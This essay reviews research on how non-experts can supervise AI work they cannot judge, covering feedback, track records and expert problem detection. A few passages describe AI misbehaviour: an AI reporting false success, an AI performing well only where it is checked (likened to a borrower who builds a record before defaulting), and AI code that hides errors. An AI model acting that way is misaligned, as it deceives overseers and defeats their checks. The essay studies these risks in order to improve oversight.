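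People can also influence the results that seem to confirm their judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings good tips, his predictions come true even when he is a poor judge of customers. Similarly, a manager might tidy the membership records before running the programs they trust most, and then credit their judgement when those programs produce fewer wrong bills.

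The waiter could test himself by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. If his judgement is good, this will cost him money, so he may choose not to do it. The gym manager can test a rejected program more cheaply, without sending anything to members, by running it on a copy of last month's records and comparing its totals with the bills they know were right. This fills in some of the missing results, but only for the kinds of charge that occurred last month.

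Selective feedback also makes wrong rejections last longer than wrong approvals, because a wrong approval may lead to a complaint but a wrong rejection produces nothing that could correct it. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never learn that it is usually fine. If one program with an unfamiliar layout fails, the manager may reject every later program that looks like it.

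The evidence is mixed on how much this harms people's judgement in practice. *Constructivist Coding* found in experiments that people performed no worse after learning from selective feedback. They used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, rather than just recording the results they saw. *Living and Learning*, which used a hiring task, instead proposes that people's beliefs follow the results they have seen, and that people can't adjust for having selected those results themselves.

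These findings may be compatible, since someone who knows a task well can make a reasonable guess about the cases they rejected. If so, selective feedback should be a bigger problem for a novice supervisor, who has less knowledge to base those guesses on. But neither abstract reports a comparison of novices with experts, so this is speculation.

### One failure, several possible causes

A failed result may not show which part of the work was at fault, or even whether the AI was. The complaint about the $30 overcharge had four possible causes, including a typing mistake at the front desk.

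A complete record of what the AI did makes it easier to find the cause of a bad result, but the search still takes judgement. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that must read the whole of a long AI session, identify every failure, and then choose the main cause of the bad result. The judge must not blame the AI for lacking a permission if the AI reported the problem, but should blame it for carrying on as though it had succeeded. A novice who sees only the bad result can't tell which of these happened.

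*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of 118 failures that one developer recorded while working with AI coding agents. Two passes through the records put 72.6% of the failures in the same one of ten categories, so even the broad type of the rest was open to dispute. About 12% of the 118 were failures of the software or service that the AI ran on, which a supervisor could easily mistake for bad work by the AI.

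It was also hard to tell whether a fix had worked. Of the 14 failures of the underlying software or service, the same kind of failure came back in four cases and didn't in one. In the other nine, the developer couldn't tell. Some fixes also caused new failures. For example, the developer added automatic syncing to stop the agents from editing out-of-date files, and the syncing caused another failure. This is only one person's project, but a manager who has only a complaint to go on will probably have more trouble than a developer with detailed records.

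### When the AI changes

If the company behind the coding agent replaces its model with a new version, the manager's experience is all with the old one. Some of that experience may still apply, but the manager can find out how much only by comparing the new results with the old ones.

In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) studied how well 240 participants at the University of Chicago could detect a change. In each round, a computer drew ten balls, one at a time. It started with a bin that gave mostly red balls, and before each draw it had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a bin that gave mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and more accurate estimates earned more money. At the end of the round, they saw which bin each ball had come from.

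Participants knew how likely a switch was and how strongly each colour pointed to each bin. Two blue balls at the start of a round can mean only a 17% chance that the bin has changed if the bins are similar and switches are rare, but more than a 90% chance if the bins are very different and switches are common. Li and colleagues varied these two features across 12 conditions, and each participant played 20 rounds in a single condition.

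People paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the system that produced them. They tended to overreact when the colours were weak evidence and switches were rare, and to underreact when the colours were strong evidence and switches were common. On average they earned $11.05, while someone who applied probability theory perfectly would have earned $12.95. They improved a little with practice, from 84% of the ideal amount in the first four rounds to 87% in the last four.

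Most of the improvement came where the colours were strong evidence. People learned less in conditions where a red ball often came right after a blue one, which made the blue one look like a false alarm. This inconsistency explained 40% of the variation in learning between conditions. That figure is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 conditions and no separate test of inconsistency.

The manager's position resembles the harder conditions. Suppose the old model's programs failed 10% of the time and the new model's fail 20%. A single failure is only twice as likely with the new model, so it is weak evidence of a change. If the manager decides to worry when at least four of the next 20 programs fail, they will miss the doubling 41% of the time. If the failure rate hasn't changed, they will raise a false alarm 13% of the time. Unlike the participants, the manager doesn't know either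 failure rate, and nobody tells them at the end of the month which of their suspicions were right.

After noticing a change, people also have to relearn which cues matter. Holzworth reports that the 29 nurses in the 1965 experiment needed 20 trials to rank the cues correctly at first, and up to 60 to do so again after researchers reversed the cues' weights.

Suppose the manager has learned that the old model's faulty programs usually came with long, apologetic summaries. If the new model writes short summaries whether or not its work is sound, that cue is useless. Collecting 60 cases at one program a week would take more than a year, and the company might well have replaced the model again by then.

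A manager who knows the date of the update does not have to detect it, and can start a new count from that day, treating the new model as untested. Even if the old model had 3,000 clean cases, the 3/*n* rule gives no bound for the new one, because *n* is back to zero.

### Where watching results is enough

Outcome feedback works best when failures appear quickly, are easy to trace, happen often and do little damage. If failures appear quickly, the supervisor sees them before approving much more work. If they are easy to trace, the supervisor can tell which piece of work was wrong, and preferably which feature of it. If they happen often, the supervisor sees enough of them to learn from before the AI changes. If they do little damage, the supervisor can let some happen, and even try work they would otherwise have rejected.

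Suppose an AI writes a program that gives each new gym member a random four-digit door code. The program stores the codes as numbers, which drops any zero at the start, so 0427 becomes 427. A member given that code can't get in and rings the front desk straight away. One code in ten starts with a zero, so after 29 codes there is a 95% chance that at least one has failed. After a few calls, the manager may notice that the codes that fail are all too short. From then on, the manager can catch a bad code before sending it out, even without being able to read the program.

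The same program might fail to cancel the codes of people who have left. A former member who can still get in has little reason to ring the front desk, so the manager could issue thousands of working codes without finding out that the old ones still work.

Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes create a kind environment on purpose. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulation produce outcomes one at a time, and the participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The manager could do something similar by creating a test membership, cancelling it and trying the code at the door that evening. The test would take little effort and give a quick, clear result, but the manager has to think of it first, and months of seeing codes work are unlikely to give them the idea.

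## What a track record lets a non-expert conclude

Even if the gym manager doesn't learn to spot a bad program from results, they can still use those results to judge whether an AI is worth using. People make similar judgments when they pick a doctor or a mechanic, and philosophers have studied when such judgments can be more than guesses.

Suppose the manager wants an AI's help to forecast how many people will visit tomorrow, so that the right number of staff come in, and to write a plan that keeps the ceiling above the swimming pool safe for thirty years. The ceiling hangs from steel rods, which the damp air could corrode where nobody looks. For each job, the manager asks two AI systems and gets different answers.

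Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject, or none they trust enough to use, and can't become an expert before they have to decide. Such a person might still find reasons to believe one expert over the other in five places:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against their rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
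- what other experts think of the two, including their formal qualifications
- any interests or biases that could distort their views
- their track records

A novice usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater knowledge, though not a conclusive one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An AI can write a fluent answer to almost any objection, so the manager should probably give this sign even less weight.

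Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The manager might likewise discount accuracy figures from the company selling the AI.

Agreement among experts and qualifications both depend on other experts' opinions, so a novice who relies on them must already have a reason to trust somebody. A track record can supply that reason, and Goldman thinks it may be the novice's best evidence.

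### Claims that anyone can check later

To check an expert's track record, a novice seems to need the right answers, which they don't have.

Goldman's solution is that a novice who can't check a claim at one time may be able to check it at another. Today most people could only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, an onlooker who understands nothing about orbits can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing.

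A driver who has no idea which part to replace can still see that the car starts after a mechanic replaces it. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, which matters because many illnesses go away without a doctor. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses an effective medicine from tens of thousands.

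The visitor forecast suits this method well because the manager can check it against the door counter at closing time. After a few weeks, they can see which AI comes closer. They should also compare both with a simple rule, such as assuming the same number of visitors as on that day last week. If the better AI misses by 20 visitors on average and the rule misses by 21, the AI's record is good mostly because attendance is predictable.

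A track record is a poor way to judge the ceiling plan. Anyone will be able to see in thirty years whether the ceiling stayed up, but the manager has to choose a plan now. Even then, the ceiling might have stayed up without the plan. And a good record at forecasting visitor numbers is little reason to trust the same AI about steel.

According to Goldman, once track records have established that some people are experts, a novice can also reasonably trust people whom those experts have trained or vouched for. The manager could therefore ask a qualified structural engineer to judge the two plans. This may well be right, but the engineer would then be supervising the AI, and the manager would only have chosen the engineer.

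### Fields where only experts can recognise success

In some fields, waiting for results doesn't help, because a novice can't recognise success even after it has happened. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can judge its results, as in axe-throwing, where anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. A field is "subtle" if it takes expertise to tell good results from bad ones, as it may in abstract painting.

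A novice can still find experts in a subtle field if an obvious field depends on it. For example, few people can judge a particle physics paper, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors produce power. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such connection, so only someone who already has expertise in it can tell who else does. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

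Goldman's method doesn't work on a cognitive island, where non-experts can't check predictions for themselves as they can with an eclipse. Structural engineering is not a cognitive island, because anyone can see that most buildings stay up. That gives outsiders good reason to trust engineers and the licences they award one another, but not to trust an AI's plan that no engineer has read.

Nguyen also describes "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are so difficult or obscure that the field temporarily works much like an island. Nguyen's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the experts were doing. The thirty-year plan probably belongs here too, because its test is simple but comes too late.

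Non-experts can also grow more confident in their mistakes without anyone being lazy or acting in bad faith. In what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, people with mistaken beliefs choose advisers who share them, and the advisers then reinforce the mistakes. If the manager believes that dangerous corrosion always shows on the surface, they will prefer a plan that relies on looking at the rods to one that includes laboratory tests, and reading that plan will make them surer that looking is enough.

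Nguyen is less pessimistic about people with some expertise. For example, if an adviser keeps raising arguments that a student comes to recognise as better than their own, the student has good reason to think the adviser knows more. A complete novice can't use this method, because it depends on recognising a better argument.

### Outsourcing work you can't judge

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, applies a similar worry to AI. Some researchers hope to have AI do much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Wentworth compares these researchers to the client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. An expert tries to explain that this is impossible but fails to convince the client.

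A client who doesn't understand the work may ask for the wrong thing or for something impossible. They also find it hard to tell a real expert from a charlatan or from someone who is confidently wrong, so with an AI, they can't reliably tell which answers to reward in training. They may not notice when the work has failed, in which case trial and error can't improve it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts these views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. If you thoroughly researched a random object in Wentworth's house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, you would usually find flaws that a buyer would have paid to avoid but hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect sales. The essay offers little evidence for this sweeping claim, and one commenter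 reports the opposite experience, that looking into popular products mostly reveals good features they hadn't known about.

The argument is weak for the visitor forecast, because the manager knows roughly what they want and sees every miss the next day. They might still ask for slightly the wrong thing. If having too few staff is much worse than having too many, a forecast in the middle of the likely range is a poor guide to staffing, because more people than that will turn up on about half of all days. But a few understaffed evenings would make this clear, and the manager could then ask for a higher number.

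The argument is much stronger for the ceiling plan. The manager may ask for a plan to stop the rods from corroding when the anchors that hold the rods in the concrete are the greater danger. The manager can't tell which of the two plans is better, and a bad plan could look fine for twenty years.

Wentworth thinks people can delegate without being full experts. A client who knows somewhat more usually does somewhat better, so Wentworth's main advice is to learn more about the subject. Better software could also prevent some mistakes, but its designers would need enough expertise to know which mistakes to prevent.

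### Is checking easier than doing?

A common reply to Wentworth is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but seeing whether it works is quick. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* makes a related point about bugs, which are much easier to confirm once someone has pointed them out than to find.

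A review published with Wentworth's essay argues that if this principle were mostly false, the world would look very different, and someone who had solved alignment would be no better able to convince people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still thinks outsourcing would need a very cautious client and strong protection against deception.

Many tasks are easier to check than to do, but checking them can still be hard. An engineer might need a month to write the ceiling plan and a week to check someone else's, but the manager could spend a year on either without succeeding. The relative ease of checking is therefore more useful to an expert who wants to save time than to a novice.

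Confirming that a fault exists is also much easier than confirming that there are none. The manager can see the problem in a photograph of a cracked rod, but "no rod will fail" is a claim about every rod in every year. Similarly, a visitor to Wei's website can see that the photos load but not whether the site is leaking passwords. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta*, a commenter imagines receiving a large piece of code from a contractor. Software can in principle verify that the code does what the client wants, but specifying that precisely enough would take at least as much work as writing the code.

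The right evidence can also make an answer easier to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check that 43 × 47 is correct. The manager can therefore ask the AI for evidence they can assess and reject work that arrives without it. In the ceiling plan, for example, the AI could propose hanging spare rods in the pool area and loading one each year until it breaks. A manager who knows nothing about metal can understand a drop in the breaking load from 500 kg to 300 kg.

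*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes something similar for alignment research. AI systems would start with the parts that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and that work would help with the conceptual parts, which are harder to evaluate. *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises the possibility that time may run out before people have learned to evaluate the rest. The spare rods are limited too, because they test only whether the rods are getting weaker and wouldn't reveal a problem with the anchors.

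### Why hiring doctors and builders works

People hire doctors and builders and are mostly satisfied, which would be puzzling if Wentworth were right about every kind of work. Economists call many of these services credence goods, which *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines as purchases where the expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A driver can tell that the car runs again but may not know whether it needed a new gearbox. The buyer of an experience good, such as wine, learns its quality by consuming it. The visitor forecast is like an experience good, while the ceiling plan is closer to a credence good.

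Customers who can't judge the work themselves get some protection from standardised products, reputation, liability and rival professionals.

Standardisation lets a customer benefit from other people's results. A patient with a common infection usually gets a drug that researchers have already tested on thousands of people, so less depends on the doctor's own ideas. The manager has some of this protection if many other gyms use the same forecasting system. The ceiling plan lacks it because the plan was written for one ceiling and no one else has tried it there, even if thousands of people use the AI that wrote it.

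Reputation and liability both give the seller a reason to do good work. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested how well they do so in an experiment with 936 participants. Economic theory predicted that either of two rules would be enough to make the market efficient, meaning that customers get the treatment they need, without too little of it (undertreatment) or too much (overtreatment). The rules were liability, which required sellers to provide a treatment that solved the customer's problem, and verifiability, which let customers check which treatment they had received.

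Liability made a crucial difference, but verifiability had a minor effect at best. Letting sellers build a reputation had little influence. Competition between sellers lowered prices and maximized trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

The experimenters in this laboratory market could enforce liability perfectly, but in real life a customer usually has to notice the failure and show who caused it. An AI also has no money or licence at stake when it gives its answer, unlike a structural engineer who signs a plan, so the manager would need a contract that makes the developer pay for failures. That might work for forecasts, but by the time a ceiling fell, the developer might no longer exist, and a payment wouldn't undo any injuries.

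Rival professionals help because another doctor can recognise bad treatment even when the patient can't. The manager could ask a second AI, but that helps only if the two AIs tend to make different mistakes. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's followers add no evidence, however many there are, because they would agree whether or not the guru was right.

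Suppose two AIs each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about ceilings and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions and both right on about 810, so when they agree, they are right 99% of the time. If they learned from similar material and share 80 of their mistakes, they will both be right on 880 questions. When they agree, they are right only 92% of the time, barely better than the 90% either achieves alone.

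In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent, but accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. The example doesn't depend on that principle, because it counts shared mistakes directly. But the manager can't count them for the ceiling plan. A human engineer would probably give a better second opinion than another AI, because the engineer is less likely to share the first AI's mistakes.

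### Right on average, wrong today

Suppose one of the AIs has forecast visitor numbers for a year and been close enough on 347 of 365 days, or 95%. If nothing else the manager has tried does as well, the manager is justified in using it without understanding how it works, just as Goldman's onlooker doesn't need to understand orbits.

But the 95% applies equally to every day. From that figure, the manager can expect about 18 bad forecasts a year but can't tell which ones to doubt. Like Goldman's novice, a supervisor has to decide whom to believe, but they also have to decide when not to believe the expert they have chosen. For that they need a cue that differs between good and bad forecasts.

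Sometimes the manager can find such a cue by sorting the record. Suppose that 15 of the 18 bad forecasts fell on public holidays, and that the AI was wrong on every holiday. A manager who notices this can reject all holiday forecasts in advance. If the pattern continues, they will catch 83% of the bad forecasts with no false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the forecasts they accept will be bad. They don't need to know statistics to do this, only to know the gym well enough to think of holidays. But sorting the record won't help if the manager can't read the only cue, as with the billing programs.

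How much this matters depends on how much harm a single mistake does. With the forecast, the manager mostly needs the average, because they can keep one extra person on call and accept 18 awkward days a year.

A good average is not enough for the ceiling plan. If an AI had written 1,000 such plans, and 990 had kept a ceiling up for thirty years, that record would be a good reason to prefer it to an AI with a worse one. But it wouldn't show whether the plan on the manager's desk would fail like the other ten.

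A good record is also weak evidence against deception. A borrower who intends to disappear with a large loan may first repay several small ones, so their record matches an honest borrower's until they disappear. An AI could likewise do well on forecasts, which the manager checks every evening, and badly on plans that nobody checks. To catch a bad plan in time, someone has to find the flaw in the plan itself, as a structural engineer might by noticing on a first reading that it never mentions the anchors.

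## How experts notice trouble before the result is known

To notice that the ceiling plan never mentions the anchors, an engineer has to expect a plan to mention them. The gym manager could read the same plan carefully and find nothing wrong, because every sentence in it might be true.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his co-workers call this skill problem detection. They use the term for the moment when people first become concerned that events are taking an unexpected turn for the worse. This concern can come well before a diagnosis, so the engineer may feel uneasy about a plan before knowing what is wrong with it.

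Suppose an experienced programmer reads the billing program that ignores refunds. They have seen many billing programs, so they have a stored pattern of what one contains. The pattern creates an expectation that the code will subtract refunds somewhere. The subtraction isn't there, which violates the expectation, so the programmer looks further, perhaps by entering a charge and an equal refund. Then they reinterpret what they are looking at. A finished program now looks like the work of an author who forgot that money sometimes goes back to members, and the programmer starts to wonder about cancelled charges too. (That suspicion happens to be wrong here, but checking it takes a minute.)

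Expectations matter most when the sign is something missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US cruiser received a report that Iraq had fired a missile toward the ship. Nearby ships should have detected a missile and sent warnings, but none did. The commander stayed ready to defend the ship but concluded that the report was probably false, which it was.

Experts can also know what to do because they recognise a pattern. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders at fires make decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another only if they couldn't fix the problem. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain that it worked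 because the commanders had learned many patterns over more than ten years of real and imagined fires.

### Two nurses and one baby

One of Klein's cases comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, a hospital ward for very sick or premature newborns. An experienced nurse was instructing a trainee who was near the end of her orientation and doing most of the work. As the instructor walked past one baby, she noticed that his colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier, and his chart showed an unstable temperature. When asked, the trainee said the baby seemed kind of sleepy. The instructor immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

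The trainee had noticed the baby's temperature fall over four readings, concluded that he was cold, and turned up the heat in the incubator. This would have been sensible if being cold had been his only problem. But it didn't treat the cause of the fall, and the extra heat might have hidden a further drop in his temperature.

Klein and his co-workers think the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin. But she lacked another way to understand the baby's condition. She took the readings to mean that the baby was getting cold. The instructor considered the same readings together with the skin and the bleeding, and saw that the baby was getting sick.

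The instructor talked the case over with the trainee afterwards and asked about the temperature, which gave the trainee a chance to learn what the falling readings had meant. If she had heard only that the baby had sepsis, she would not have learned which of the signs mattered.

### Do small signs add up?

In 1986 the management researcher Cowan proposed that people recognise a problem when small gaps between the current situation and the one they want add up past a threshold. If this is right, novices who watched patiently would eventually recognise problems too, though rather late.

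Klein and his co-workers object that this leaves out the hard part, which is recognizing a discrepancy in the first place. The instructor was worried from her first glance, before she had anything to add up, while the trainee had four falling readings and wasn't alarmed. They also argue that people detect problems by comparing what they see with what they expected, more than with what they want. The trainee did see that the baby's temperature was lower than it should be, and she tried to raise it with a heater.

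People also explain signs away. Someone who has found innocent explanations for three oddities may be more attached to the innocent story when a fourth appears. Their doubt could then shrink as the evidence grows, until something undeniable makes them suddenly give up the story. Klein and his co-workers offer this as a prediction for others to test.

None of this refutes Cowan outright. In some of the incidents, people became concerned only after seeing several anomalies, although Klein's group suspects that how the anomalies fitted together mattered more than their number. A defender of Cowan could also say that expertise sets the weight of each sign. Mottled skin alone might take the instructor past the threshold, while the trainee gives it no weight. It would be hard to distinguish that version from Klein's using anecdotes alone. But even on that version, waiting for more signs doesn't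 help a novice who gives them no weight.

### What nurses remember

Klein and his colleagues relied mostly on retrospective interviews. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents that researchers had collected from nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and added eight new interviews with surgeons and wildland firefighters. Memory can distort such accounts, so the team used them to generate hypotheses and did not count how often anything happened.

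The stories people remember may also make intuition look better than it is. One nurse believed that a shaking, pale baby had low blood sugar, even though a test strip put it above the critical level of 45. She repeated the test several times and still distrusted it. A laboratory test then gave a reading of 25. A nurse who distrusts a normal result and turns out to be wrong may have felt just as sure, but her story is much less memorable.

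Militello (1995) partly corrected for this in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* by asking nurses about false alarms and missed cases as well as correct suspicions. The study concerned necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20–40% of the babies who get it. Even babies without the disease are likely to show all of its early signs at some point during their stay in the unit.

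The nurses looked for a combination of signs rather than relying on any single early one. They mentioned a swelling belly, for example, in 29% of their assessments at the lowest level of concern and in only 19% at the highest, perhaps because by then they had more alarming signs to mention. One or two early digestive signs made them watch the baby more closely. Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour, usually made them notify a doctor or senior nurse. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling a doctor immediately.

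This looks a little like Cowan's threshold, except that the nurse has to know which signs belong together before counting them. Textbooks often didn't help much, because they listed the signs without separating early from late ones.

Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in such units, and five with one to three years there. To Militello's surprise, the two groups described few differences in strategy, possibly because the less experienced nurses were not really novices. All of them had been nursing for at least two years, which may be enough to learn the pattern. But with only five people in one group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The interviews also recorded only how nurses describe their reasoning and did not measure how many sick babies they catch.

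If two years is enough, that is more encouraging for someone who wants to become an expert than for the gym manager, because a new nurse spends those years among colleagues who can explain what they see.

Experts may need help to explain how they notice trouble. Kahneman and Klein describe an earlier study of neonatal nurses who could detect infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a person with ordinary medical knowledge might have misread them. One of the researchers and a new co-author later confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and turned them into a training programme, which gave new nurses task information drawn from the experienced nurses' intuition.

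### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong and Klein had spent his studying people whose intuitions were good.

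A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander's hunch deserves attention. Public information is unlikely to predict how a particular share will perform, because if it did, the price would already reflect it. A trader may therefore have decades of practice and strong hunches but no skill. The cues don't have to be perfect, though. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but their judgement still improves with experience.

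Billing programs meet the first condition, since the missing subtraction is an excellent cue. The manager doesn't meet the second, because the complaints come late and even prompt ones wouldn't help someone learn to read Python. An experienced programmer may meet both conditions, at least for the kinds of program they have worked on.

Expertise is often patchy, or "fractionated", as Kahneman and Klein put it. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and both the auditor and the client may find it hard to tell where the skill ends. Similarly, someone supervising an AI might be good at finding its honest mistakes but not especially good at finding deception.

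### What experts miss

Noticing more may not make experts' judgements more accurate. In the lens-model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, experts applied their rules more consistently than novices once the researchers controlled for features of the task, but the experts didn't weight the cues better, and their accuracy was not significantly higher.

This is weaker evidence against expertise than it looks. The comparison is between different tasks, and those given to experts were less predictable. Most tasks also supplied the cues, which leaves little room for a skill that consists largely of finding them. There is even a hint that experts were using signs the researchers had left out. The part of their judgements that the listed cues couldn't explain had a correlation of 0.17 with the unexplained part of the truth, compared with 0.03 for novices. (Experts might instead have been combining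 the listed cues in more complicated ways.)

Studies of doctors' gut feelings provide a more direct test, because doctors record the feeling before anyone knows how ill the child is. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes one such study of children whose clinical assessment had suggested nothing severe. Acting on the feeling that something was wrong could have caught two of six missed cases of serious illness, but would also have raised 44 false alarms, or one real case in every 23 alarms. Many parents would probably accept 44 unnecessary referrals to save two very sick children, but the feeling was much less accurate than the nurses' stories suggest.

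Experience seems to help a little. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, the feeling that a feverish child was seriously ill had limited predictive value, particularly when it came from junior doctors. A doctor's sense that the illness would pass by itself was more useful, since it did predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, a clinician's gut feeling didn't predict whether the child would come back sicker. But the feeling tended to accompany signs such as pallor and wheezing, so it may have summarized signs the clinician had also recorded. Such a summary is still useful to a busy doctor, even if it adds nothing to a statistical model that already includes those signs.

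Knowledge can also make it easier to explain a warning away. In studies of emergencies in nuclear power plants and steel mills, operators clung to a diagnosis that had been correct, or at least reasonable, when they first made it. Often someone who had just arrived saw the problem. These newcomers had no earlier diagnosis to defend. A novice supervisor wouldn't either, but would lack the newcomers' training.

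Experts can also miss things because they are looking for something else. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths). The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 didn't see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

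The gorilla result is not evidence that expertise makes people blind. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla either, and that the radiologists were better at finding nodules. But experts also miss more important things. In another study it reviews, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and 66% of them failed to report a large breast mass.

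Experts can catch many more problems when they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In a routine reading, brain or spine specialists missed the lesions in 21 patients, a catch rate of 65%. The researchers told two radiologists to look for that kind of lesion, and on average the radiologists found at least one in more than 92% of the patients. Every patient had a lesion, so these figures don't include a false alarm rate, which the instruction may also have raised.

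Experience may therefore help mainly with the kinds of trouble it has taught people to expect. Guns are part of police work, and during a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced officers failed to notice one on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Experience made little difference when researchers tested anaesthetists with something unrelated to their work. They hid a gorilla in a chest X-ray and showed it to 699 anaesthetists and trainees, and about 5% reported it. Hults and colleagues suggest that training may teach people to expect some things they previously didn't, without making them better at noticing what they still don't expect.

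### Mistakes that no person would make

An expert's advantage in checking AI work may depend on whether AI makes the kinds of mistakes the expert has learned to expect from people.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models don't err in the patterns we expect from people. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so one error in calculus suggests there will be others, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Language models, they say, make errors scattered across easy and hard subjects, and sound equally confident throughout. If so, three sound pages from a model give a reviewer less reason to trust the fourth than three sound pages from a person would. The essay reports no measurements, and it describes the models of early 2025, so the errors of current models may be less random.

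The mathematician Terence Tao has a similar complaint. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he says flawed AI proofs look perfect on the surface. The errors are subtle, but once found they turn out to be stupid, and "no human would have actually made that mistake". He also tells Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation* (2026), that AI arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Tao is describing what the errors look like in these remarks and does not address how common they are.

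AI-written programs could mislead an experienced reviewer who relies on sloppiness as a sign of flaws. Suppose that 10% of programs are flawed, whoever writes them. When people write them, 60% of the flawed programs look sloppy, compared with 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 of these programs, 760 will look tidy and 40 of those will be flawed, so a tidy program has about a 5% chance of being flawed. Now suppose that an AI writes the programs and they all look tidy. Each has a 10% chance of being flawed, but a reviewer who judges them by experience with human work will put the chance at about 5%. If the reviewer closely reads only the programs that look sloppy, they could catch up to 60% of the flawed programs written by people, but they will catch none of the AI's.

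These figures are invented, but something similar happens with real code. Programmers learn to be wary of complicated code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared over 500,000 samples and found that the AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, yet contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also describes AI code as often compact and regular, and advises reviewers not to focus only on excessive complexity.

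AI code also fails differently from human code. According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI code, such code tends to hide errors and keep running, for example by catching an error without reporting it. Human developers do this less often or in other ways, so ordinary review practices are not designed to catch it. When a person forgets to handle an error, the program often crashes and makes the failure visible, whereas discarding the error leaves the defect hidden.

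*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses blog posts and Reddit discussions to build a theory of how AI changes code review. Programmers reported that they look less closely at polished code and so approve it faster. Some had learned to compensate by treating all AI code with suspicion, which takes longer. Programmers also missed having an author to ask. Reviewers' expectations come partly from knowing what the author was trying to do, and with AI code they may have to work this out from the code itself.

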